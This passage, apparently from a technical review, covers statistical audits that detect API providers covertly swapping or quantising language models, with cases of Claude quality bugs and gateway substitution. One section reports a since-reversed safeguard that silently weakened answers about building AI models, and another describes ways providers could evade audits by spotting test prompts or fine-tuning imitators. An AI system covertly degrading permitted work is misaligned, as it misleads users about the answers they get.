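| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
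| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests aim for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so a test that could not tell the models apart would score about 0.05. By that standard, neither test is useful for detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. They are better at detecting larger changes. The rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider secretly added a system prompt that encouraged harmful answers.

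These audits collect up to 3,000 tokens each. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies of other models with about 300 tokens, because a shared seed removes the randomness of sampling.

### Quantised copies and mixtures

Cai and colleagues tested several text-only methods against a provider trying to escape detection. In one experiment they trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. The classifiers were right 48.7 to 51.7 per cent of the time when distinguishing an original model from its 8-bit copy, no better than chance. In earlier work, such classifiers had recognised different models about 98 per cent of the time and separated large from small members of a family about 80 per cent of the time.

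Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because an 8-bit copy gives the same name as the original. The models named their family and developer, but fewer than 5 per cent of their answers about size or precision were correct.

The string comparison also did poorly on smaller models. Even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy, its power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near the 5 per cent expected by chance. It worked better on models with 70 billion weights, but its power fell as the provider mixed in more genuine answers. The distance $D$ is proportional to the square of the share of requests diverted to the copy, so diverting a fifth of them reduces $D$ to a twenty-fifth of its value when all are diverted.

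The weak result for small models is hard to reconcile with the simulations by Gao and colleagues, in which the same test did well against 8-bit copies. Both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, so the prompts probably don't explain the difference. It may come from the choice of models or the way each group calculated significance. The measurements by Zhu and colleagues, with other models and shorter answers, agree with the weak result. Relying on the median of 77.4 per cent would be unwise when auditing a small model for 8-bit serving.

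Failing to detect an 8-bit copy may not be a mistake, since many customers would accept one. But all the tests so far assume that both sides sample in the same way, so they can lead to a false accusation of fraud because a provider uses a different temperature.

### Scoring answers when the settings are unknown

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, tries to remove the shift that a provider's settings cause in all its answers before it looks for the few strange ones that partial substitution adds. The test has four steps:

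1. The verifier feeds each answer into its own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising it is.
2. It finds one temperature at which the batch as a whole is as surprising as the model would expect.
3. It counts the answers that are still far too surprising at that temperature.
4. It compares the count with the threshold for the worst legitimate configuration.

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. At each position, the model's own probabilities also determine the average surprise and its variance. For an answer of $L$ tokens at temperature $T$, the score is

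$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\,(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise the model expects there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-token answer has an expected surprise of 0.5 per token and a standard deviation of 0.9 per token. The expected total is 15, and the denominator is about 4.9. An answer with a total of 20 scores about 1, which is ordinary. An answer with a total of 33 scores about 3.7 and counts as strange, because the limit is 3.

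If the provider samples at a higher temperature than the verifier assumed, all the scores rise, so the verifier tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that makes the scores add up to nearly zero. A few diverted answers hardly affect this choice. When a tenth of short answers came from the previous Qwen release, the fitted temperature rose from 0.50 to 0.57 on average.

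If scores followed an ideal bell curve, about one answer in 740 would score above 3, or 0.27 in a batch of 200. The actual thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 strange answers in 200. The test has to accept all honest settings, and settings such as penalties for repeated words produce far more strange answers than a bell curve would, even after the temperature adjustment.

### How well it worked on real services

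TokenRhythm tested 26 services that it considered honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and 9 offering Google's Gemma-4-31B. It used answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and answers of up to 400 tokens at each provider's default settings. The test would wrongly flag any given service in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

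To measure power, the company mixed real answers from substitute models with genuine answers from its own copy. These are the detection rates for a provider that diverts a tenth of 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
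| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power is at least 69 per cent in 13 of the 16 settings. If the provider diverts only 5 per cent of requests, the test detects models from another developer in 54 to 96 per cent of audits. It detects the previous Qwen release in about a tenth of audits with short answers.

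The zero in the table is more worrying than the other weak results, because more requests don't help. With 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted, the test caught this substitute in only 7 per cent of audits. It caught the same model from an outside provider in 98 per cent of audits with just 200 requests. Whether a substitute passes can therefore depend on how it is served. One reason may be that the developer's default settings favour likely wording, so the answers are rarely surprising enough to count. *API-TAIL* reports no experiment that would settle this.

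TokenRhythm also set thresholds for the string comparison and the rank test that covered the same legitimate configurations. With short answers and a tenth of requests diverted, both tests had zero power against the previous Qwen release and against Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A test that reacts to any shift needs a very high threshold to accept every legitimate configuration. Without the temperature adjustment, the company's own test also dropped to zero power in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. That supports the explanation, but the older tests ran in versions adapted by a competitor, and the string comparison had only two answers per prompt instead of ten. A separate check with Qwen and ten answers per prompt also gave zero power, even with a quarter of requests diverted.

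The verifier needs the open weights for all of this. The lists of the 20 most likely tokens that some services return would be a poor replacement. When TokenRhythm scored long Qwen answers using only the top 20 tokens, the power fell from 69 to 8 per cent, because the tokens that reveal a substitute are much further down the list.

### How the test decides who is honest

No outsider knows for certain which of the 26 services were honest, so TokenRhythm inferred it from their documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. A service qualified if it documented no system prompt of its own and either advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or did not state its precision. If one of these services had secretly diverted requests and passed the test, its pass would have wrongly counted as evidence that the test rarely flags honest providers.

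The test counts 8-bit serving as honest, so it does not help a customer who paid for 16-bit weights and received 8-bit ones. It is nearly as tolerant of 4-bit weights. The simulated honest audits that set the threshold include copies with 4-bit integer weights, although the set of 26 services excludes those that openly serve a 4-bit format. With short answers, the test flagged the excluded 4-bit services in at most 1.3 per cent of audits. With long answers, it flagged those serving Gemma in 2 to 53 per cent of audits, but most of these also ignored the requested temperature, so it is unclear what caused the alarms.

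### Making the honest settings part of the claim

Fitting a temperature works for single short answers. In a coding agent, the provider's settings affect a long chain of actions, and a single adjustment cannot undo their effect. An honest provider may also turn off reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. In a November 2026 preprint, Lu and colleagues found that the string comparison and the rank test rejected every honest service that ran Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning turned off.

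When Lu and colleagues compared agents only with the default configuration, increasing the number of task batches from one to four raised the average false-alarm rate for open models from 23.7 to 37.0 per cent. The rate rose because the test assumed that there is only one honest configuration, and a larger sample makes any departure from it easier to detect.

To test whether a wider tolerance would solve the problem, Lu and colleagues chose the smallest one that would let every honest configuration pass at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. They chose it after seeing the honest results, which gave this remedy the best possible chance. With that tolerance, the test caught none of the three derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B and flagged only 26.3 per cent of audits across all substitutes.

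Some honest configurations moved the agent further from the default than the derivatives did, so any limit on distance from the default that accepts every honest configuration also accepts the derivatives.

Their alternative, CertClaim, draws no such circle. The claim becomes "this is model M, served in one of these configurations", and the verifier compares the service with each configuration separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, the list has nine entries: the default, one preset with reasoning and two without, two system prompts, two 8-bit versions, and one in which the provider adds notes about the project to the prompt. The audit then runs as follows:

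1. The verifier runs the claimed model on several batches of coding tasks in every listed configuration.
2. It gives the service similar tasks, using agent software that the verifier controls, and records the agent's behaviour. This includes how often the agent inspects, edits and tests files, and how many requests it makes.
3. It also sends ordinary prompts outside the coding session and examines the answers with other tests, such as the rank test.
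4. For each configuration, it calculates how unlikely each kind of evidence would be if the service used that configuration.
5. It accuses the provider only if the evidence rules out every configuration on the list.

The result for each kind of evidence is a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this extreme if the configuration is the real one. For configuration $g$, the verifier takes the smallest p-value and multiplies it by the number of kinds of evidence, $m$, because several tests have several chances to raise a false alarm:

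$$p_g = \min\bigl(1,\; m \times \text{smallest p-value for } g\bigr)$$

It rejects the claim if even the largest $p_g$ is 0.05 or less. Suppose a claim allows two configurations, and a substitute produces these invented results:

| Configuration | Agent behaviour | Ranked answers | Combined, $p_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

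The agent's behaviour fits the first configuration, and the ranked answers fit the second. An honest provider uses one configuration throughout the audit, and neither configuration fits both results, so the verifier rejects the claim. It would have no reason to reject if it could match each kind of evidence to a different configuration. In the experiments, requiring one configuration to fit both kinds of evidence raised detection of the 4-bit Qwen copy from 66.7 to 100 per cent when the provider served it in an authorised configuration.

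The false-alarm guarantee follows from the same rule. An honest provider's real configuration is on the list, so the verifier can accuse the provider only if it rejects that configuration too. This happens at most 5 per cent of the time, however far apart the other configurations are.

### What the separate comparisons catch

Listing the configurations is not enough to detect the closest copies. The three Qwen derivatives behaved so much like the original that the agent's behaviour alone could not reliably distinguish them in one batch, even from the nearest honest configuration. The tests on ordinary prompts detected them because those tests are more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Calibrating each configuration separately kept these sensitive tests from wrongly flagging honest providers.

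No single test was enough for every model. After the same calibration, the string comparison distinguished five closed models from all their substitutes, but did worse than chance on the Qwen copy that no longer refuses requests. When Lu and colleagues combined the evidence, they detected an average of 97 per cent of substitutes at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent across 18 settings, which covered eight claimed models, two kinds of agent software and three sets of tasks.

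Most of the missed substitutes were blends of weights. Lu and colleagues mixed the coding model Devstral-Small-2507 with 10 or 25 per cent of its predecessor's weights, and the resulting blends were closer to the original than some honest configurations were. The rank test detected these blends at most 8.3 per cent of the time, even with 1,600 prompts.

Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on the power of any such test. If the test keeps false alarms at 5 per cent, its chance of detecting a substitute is at most 5 per cent plus the total variation distance between the substitute's audit results and those of the nearest listed configuration. At a distance of 0.1, the limit is 15 per cent. Adding a configuration to the list can lower the limit but never raise it.

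The results for partial substitution cover fairly large shares of traffic. With one batch of tasks, the method caught 88.3 to 100 per cent of services that diverted half their traffic, and 70.8 to 100 per cent of those that diverted about a quarter. A batch contains only six agent sessions, so if a provider diverted a tenth of sessions at random, more than half of batches would contain no diverted session. For those batches, the verifier would have to rely on the ordinary prompts.

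Those prompts are also easier for a provider to recognise, because they don't look like requests from a coding agent. When a simulated provider answered half of the rank-test prompts with the genuine model, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 15 per cent. The coding tasks can also reveal the audit. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier identified at least 99.6 per cent of audits built from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1 per cent of those built from real bug reports from the same projects as other customers' requests.

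### How far to trust the two preprints

In both preprints, the researchers tested their own method, chose the substitutes and ran the competing tests. TokenRhythm is a company, and five of the seven researchers behind CertClaim list an affiliation with StepFun, an AI developer. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it gave the researchers some freedom to adjust the outcome. TokenRhythm reduced that freedom by fixing the configurations, thresholds and comparisons before it scored any answers from the services. Lu and colleagues settled one rule later, after a test in an earlier version of their method had caused it to reject honest services. They then added a check that excludes that test.

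The two groups also judge false-alarm rates differently. TokenRhythm allows up to 10 per cent for any honest service. Lu and colleagues aim for 5 per cent, but count a setting as valid if the true rate could plausibly be that low given sampling error, so a measured rate of 7.1 per cent qualified for one coding model.

For closed models, the identity of the reference model is uncertain. Lu and colleagues reached GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5.5 and three others through a commercial gateway, a service that passes requests on to the developers. They acknowledge that the gateway's model names do not prove which version answered. If the gateway served something else during both calibration and testing, the experiment would still show that the method can distinguish two services, but not that one of them was the named model.

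Both methods depend on a complete list of honest settings. TokenRhythm's test flagged Qwen's own developer far too often when the list omitted the penalties for repeated words. Lu and colleagues tried a few harmless settings that were not on their lists, such as a temperature of 1.3, but left them out of all their performance figures. Their guarantee does not cover a provider that uses such an unlisted setting.

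The verifier currently writes the list from model documentation and common practice, so two verifiers can disagree about whether the same kind of compressed copy is a substitute. *API-TAIL* includes 4-bit integer weights among the configurations its threshold must accept, while Lu and colleagues count the developer's official 4-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute. Providers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the configurations they use. A provider that listed a 4-bit copy would pass the test with it, but customers would know about the copy before they paid.

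## When a substitute passes and the loss is real

A customer who pays for a full-precision model and unknowingly gets a 4-bit copy has a complaint about quality only if the copy is worse in some way that matters to them. If none of the customer's tests can tell the two apart, it is natural to conclude that the customer has lost nothing. This is the strongest argument for a generous tolerance, and it has three premises:

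1. A customer pays for a model's answers, not for its weights.
2. The customer's tests measure everything about the answers that the customer cares about.
3. The tests find no difference between the substitute and the claimed model.

The argument is sound in the ideal case. If two services matched in the probability of every response to every prompt, nobody could get better answers by switching between them.

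Most customers pay only for a model's answers, but some require a specific model. A researcher who names a model in a paper needs that one, because others will try to repeat the work with it. A hospital may have permission to use only one tested version. A customer can also lose money when the answers are the same, by paying double for the 4-bit copy that another company openly sells at half the price.

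A test that finds no difference between two models may have been too small to detect one. Even a large test supports treating them as the same only if it covers what the customer cares about, and coverage is the weakest part of the argument. Most tests report an average over short questions chosen in advance. Gains and losses can cancel in such an average, and a small error rate on short questions can become a large one over a long task.

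### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose the claimed model and a substitute each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, but 120 individual answers differ in whether they are right:

| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed model right | 740 | 60 |
| Claimed model wrong | 60 | 140 |

Both models score 80 per cent. If their averages are also equal in general, a larger test of average accuracy will not distinguish them either. A customer who sends new questions every day and values every answer equally has lost nothing. But another customer may have checked the 800 correct answers and built a product on them, and 60 of those answers, or 7.5 per cent, are now wrong. The 60 newly correct answers help little if the customer had already assigned those questions to a person.

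Researchers call these changed answers flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with introducing the measure for compressed language models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a real case almost as balanced as the invented one. It used chat models as judges, which pick the better of two answers. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B changed 6.37 per cent of the original's decisions. Of these, 94 went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points.

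Other compressed models changed less. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B is a reward model, which scores answers for use in training other models. Compressed to 4 bits, it changed 2.68 per cent of its decisions and lost 0.34 points of accuracy, a loss small enough to be chance. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, compressed a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. The 4-bit copy changed 265 of 9,000 answers, and its accuracy barely changed. But its underlying scores could shift towards those the model gives for an averaged image in place of the real one, so the copy may rely less on the picture even where its answer stays the same.

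For average accuracy on short questions, this evidence mostly supports the argument for tolerance. Some of the answers would have changed without any compression. In Xin and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems, a difference in server load alone changed 2.5 per cent of answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that subtracts the flips caused by restarts, batch changes and different serving software. Without this subtraction, a count of flips exaggerates the effect of compression.

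### Which answers change

A judge model prefers one answer by some margin $m$, the difference between its two scores. Compression adds an error to that difference, and the decision flips if the error is large enough to reverse it. *The Vulnerability Window* treats the error as a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

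where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Margin | Chance that the decision flips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 σ | 31% |
| 1 σ | 16% |
| 2 σ | 2.3% |
| 3 σ | 0.1% |

Measurements on six reward models followed this curve closely, with slightly fewer flips than predicted. In four other settings, 95.7 to 97.7 per cent of the flips came from decisions with a margin below 2σ. Some models change more decisions than others because more of their decisions are close. Close decisions made up 33 per cent of the total for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 per cent for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which changed 37.6 per cent of its decisions at 4 bits.

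The number of flips in a test therefore depends on how many close decisions it includes. If a test has 900 easy questions with a margin of 3σ and 100 hard ones with a margin of 0.5σ, compression would change about one of the easy answers and 31 of the hard ones. A test with only easy questions would show almost no difference, but a customer who uses the model mainly for hard cases would see almost a third of those answers change.

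Often the original was unsure about those cases too, and a flip only replaces one guess with another. But the changes are not always neutral. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit compression lowered the probability that models gave to the true answer, disproportionately on questions where the original's confidence was already low. Some of the original's guesses were better than chance, and compression made them worse.

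*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) tested compressed models on questions designed to reveal prejudice, and uncertain answers were again the most likely to change. The models' confidence changed unpredictably from answer to answer, but the changes centred on zero. A compressed model can therefore have nearly the same average bias score as the original and still treat particular questions differently. Bias is only one kind of safety-related behaviour, so these results don't show whether a compressed model refuses the same dangerous requests as the original.

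Tightening a limit on KL divergence reduces flips less than proportionally. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. The fitted exponent averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 on five sets of text. A verifier who makes the KL tolerance 100 times stricter therefore cuts flips by only about a factor of ten. Wood and Stringer's two compressed copies of Mistral-7B fit this pattern. The better copy had about one-ninth the KL divergence of the other but still changed about one-third as many tokens.

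### Small losses over long tasks

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task correctly 99.5 per cent of the time with the claimed model and 99.0 per cent of the time with the substitute. If any error ruins the task and errors are independent, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is the per-step reliability raised to the power $n$:

| Steps in the task | Claimed model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
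| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |

In a test of 200 single steps, the verifier would expect one error from the claimed model and two from the substitute, which is too small a difference to tell the models apart. Distinguishing them with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power takes about 1,600 graded single steps, or about 25 complete tasks of 100 steps each. The complete tasks require more computation but produce far fewer results to grade.

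The difference is smaller than the table shows if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, the success rates over 100 steps are about 95 and 90 per cent. The difference can also be larger, because an error can make later errors more likely, for example when an agent builds on a wrong assumption.

There is less evidence on how compression affects long tasks than on flips. *One Model, Two Precisions* cites work in which a compressed model differed most from the original at tokens where several continuations were plausible. A change at such a token can redirect a long chain of reasoning, though the new direction may be just as good. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests for companies that host its open model Kimi. One uses competition mathematics problems that need long answers, because these reveal damage from quantisation and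 cache faults that short benchmarks miss. The page also warns that errors in calling outside tools compound in agents. These are a developer's practical observations rather than a controlled comparison, but they agree with the arithmetic.

### Four kinds of event behind a complaint

Customers who complain that a model has got worse may have encountered a bug, a changed setting, an announced fallback to another model or a covert substitution, and the answers alone seldom show which.

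| Case | What changed | Kind of event | What customers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing and choice of tokens | Bugs | Status notices and a full account in September |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Changed setting | A message in the product at the time |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Loss of earlier reasoning | Bug | An account in April |
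| Claude Code, April 2026 | An instruction to be brief | Changed setting | The same account, after the company had reversed the change |
| Claude Fable 5, from June 2026 | An Opus model answers flagged requests | Disclosed fallback | The launch post, and a notice each time |
| Claude Fable 5, as launched | Weaker answers about building AI models | Hidden restriction | A passage in the system card, but no notice |
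| Kimi K2 at outside vendors, 2025 | Tool calls | Serving faults in some cases, otherwise unclear | Moonshot's public comparison |
| Ten API gateways, study published 2026 | Answers that resembled other models' | Suspected covert substitution | No disclosure that the researchers could find |

### Bugs and changed settings in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of its Claude models. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

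The average share understates the harm to some customers, because someone who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Suppose 1,000 customers send ten requests each. If a bug affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, about 77 customers get a bad answer, and nearly all of them get only one. If each customer always stays with the same server, eight customers get only bad answers at the same error rate. An audit that averages over all requests cannot distinguish the two cases.

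The other two bugs affected how the software chose tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe them as a single bug, but Anthropic attributes the stray Thai and Chinese characters to a misconfiguration and the loss of the most probable token to a separate compiler fault.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. The company explains that the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When an agent can repair its own errors, a fault does less harm but is also harder for a test to find. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and the full account followed five days later. Some users had alleged that Anthropic degraded its models to save money. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that the company denied this and blamed unrelated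 bugs.

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had a different mix of causes, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, to shorten delays, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works through a problem before it acts. It told users about the change within the product. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

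On 26 March the company introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude then continued its work without a record of why it had made earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep messages short. Weeks of testing had shown no loss, but after complaints the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a drop of 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

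None of the three changes altered the weights, so comparing weight files would not have revealed any of them. The brevity instruction is also a counterexample to the premise that a customer's tests cover what matters. The developer has far more resources for testing than any customer, and its first set of tests still missed the loss.

Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, reports a class action in a California federal court alleging that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid subscriptions between 4 March and 6 May 2026. Panin's company sells hardware for running models without such providers, so he has an interest in the dispute. He describes all three changes as intentional, but Anthropic calls the loss of reasoning a bug.

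### An announced fallback and a hidden restriction

Reports in 2026 that an Opus model had answered requests for Claude Fable 5 describe a fallback that Anthropic announced at launch on 9 June. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened and estimated that it would happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. According to a later Anthropic help page, the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it.

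The system card, a technical document published the same day, described another safeguard, whose original wording Willison (2026) quotes. When a user asked about developing advanced language models, the company would make Fable's answers less effective instead of handing the request to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or fine-tuning a small part of the model, and the user would see no notice. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, the card estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

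*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after protests, the company apologised on 11 June and said these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new description on the same date. The original safeguard was publicly documented, but a customer who got a weakened answer had no way to know it had been weakened. That answer would have come from a derivative of Fable if the safeguard used fine-tuning, or from Fable's unchanged weights if it altered the prompt, rather than from an unrelated model.

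Even when a fallback is disclosed, test results can be misleading if the evaluator doesn't check the notices. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, explains that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a log, not in the answer. An evaluator who collected only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index.

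Another evaluator, Vals AI, scored Fable twice, once with the fallback answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. A customer in biology who looked only at the overall score would have missed that drop.

### Models from outside vendors and gateways

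Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2, so other companies can host the model and sell access to it. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares these vendors with the official service on tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run another program, such as a search. It checks whether a vendor's copy calls a tool on the same prompts as the official one, and whether the call follows the required format. Moonshot reports significant differences between vendors and warns that customers who choose by price and speed may overlook them.

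Some of these differences had an innocent cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official results using the vLLM serving program. The engineer ran into problems with the chat template, the file that converts a conversation into the text the model reads. Moonshot's model files needed updated templates for the best results. A vendor could therefore have served the published weights honestly and still have failed. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with these vendors and also supplies the reference.

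Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten unnamed gateways, which resell models from several developers through one account. They first sent 55 questions, 12 times each, to 24 models through the developers' own services and recorded features of each answer, such as whether it was right and how many reasoning steps it had. They trained a classifier for each model on these features, then sent the questions five times to each gateway.

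The classifier recognised 97 per cent of the answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5's. Of the nine gateways that offered the model, one matched this figure and four scored between 89 and 95 per cent. The remaining four scored 71, 48, 35 and 13 per cent.

If the low scores came entirely from swapped models, the worst gateway would have served GPT-5 on only about one request in seven. But the classifier uses features such as the length of an answer, which a hidden system prompt or a shortened response can also change. In one check, it matched none of five unfamiliar models to a known one, which makes false matches less likely but doesn't show how often a genuine model under unusual settings fails to match. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the results as possible substitution rather than proven fraud.

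They also found that customers can be overcharged as well as given a different model. One gateway's answers matched GPT-5 92 per cent of the time, but it charged 62.8 per cent more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, which no test of the answers would have caught.

### When a tolerance becomes a weakness

A tolerance is most dangerous when the provider profits from the difference. Honest providers deviate for reasons such as their choice of hardware, so they land at scattered points inside the limit. A bug also harms customers, but the provider has no reason to keep it. A provider that saves money by deviating has a reason to go right up to the limit. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the tolerance let a provider send 40 per cent of requests to the substitute. If each of those requests saves 0.6 cents, the provider gains 2,400 dollars per million requests and can undercut honest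 rivals.

The corresponding safeguard is to make substitution unprofitable. Customers can demand a penalty larger than the expected gain, as in TAO, or providers can sell each compressed version openly at its own price. A penalty ties up honest providers' money and punishes some of them by mistake. With separate prices, providers have to reveal how they serve their models and can't quietly move requests to a cheaper version when demand is high.

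A tolerance on the average also fails when the losses fall on requests that the test rarely samples. Suppose a category makes up 1 per cent of traffic, and its error rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent. The overall error rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points. Detecting that rise takes about 31,000 graded answers if errors are otherwise as rare as in the earlier example. If the verifier samples the category directly, about 20 answers are enough to detect the change.

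The verifier should therefore test rare and costly categories separately, including long tasks, and give each its own limit. This helps only with categories someone has thought of, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With five categories and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in each, an honest provider would fail at least one about 23 per cent of the time. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent per category reduces that to about 5 per cent, but distinguishing a "yes" share of 55 per cent from 50 per cent then takes about 1,000 answers per category, or 5,000 in all, compared with 620 for the single test.

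No tolerance protects a customer if the provider recognises the test requests and uses the claimed model only for those. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of Moonshot's test in another evaluation program, replays the official prompts, which are public. Publishing the test is also useful, since the engineer who worked on vLLM's tool calls used it to find faults. A sensible compromise is to publish one set of prompts for repairs and keep another secret for audits. The secret set should look like ordinary traffic, and the verifier has to replace it regularly. Realistic tasks take more work to grade, and vendors have to accept a verdict they cannot fully check.

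Secrecy does not help if the test measures something a provider can imitate. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which showed that fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass tests that identify models by their characteristic answers. More data does not help either if the measured values match those of an honest configuration, because Lu and colleagues proved that the test then detects the substitute no more often than it raises false alarms. The verifier has to combine different kinds of evidence, including the quality of the work itself, and calibrate each kind separately.

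Losses can also accumulate if the verifier resets the reference after each update. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 points of per-step reliability and each update loses 0.1. Five updates would each pass, but together they would lower reliability from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent and success on a 100-step task from 61 to 37 per cent. Overall scores may not reveal such changes. Panin cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 10.9 per cent of individual predictions got worse across API updates. Even updates that raised overall accuracy usually broke some predictions that previously worked.

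To prevent this, the verifier can compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and limit the total change. For an open model, this means storing the old weights and paying to run them. For a closed model, only the developer can keep the old version running, so a customer has to save the old version's answers to a fixed set of questions while it is still available. Saved answers take little storage, but they allow comparisons only on those questions.
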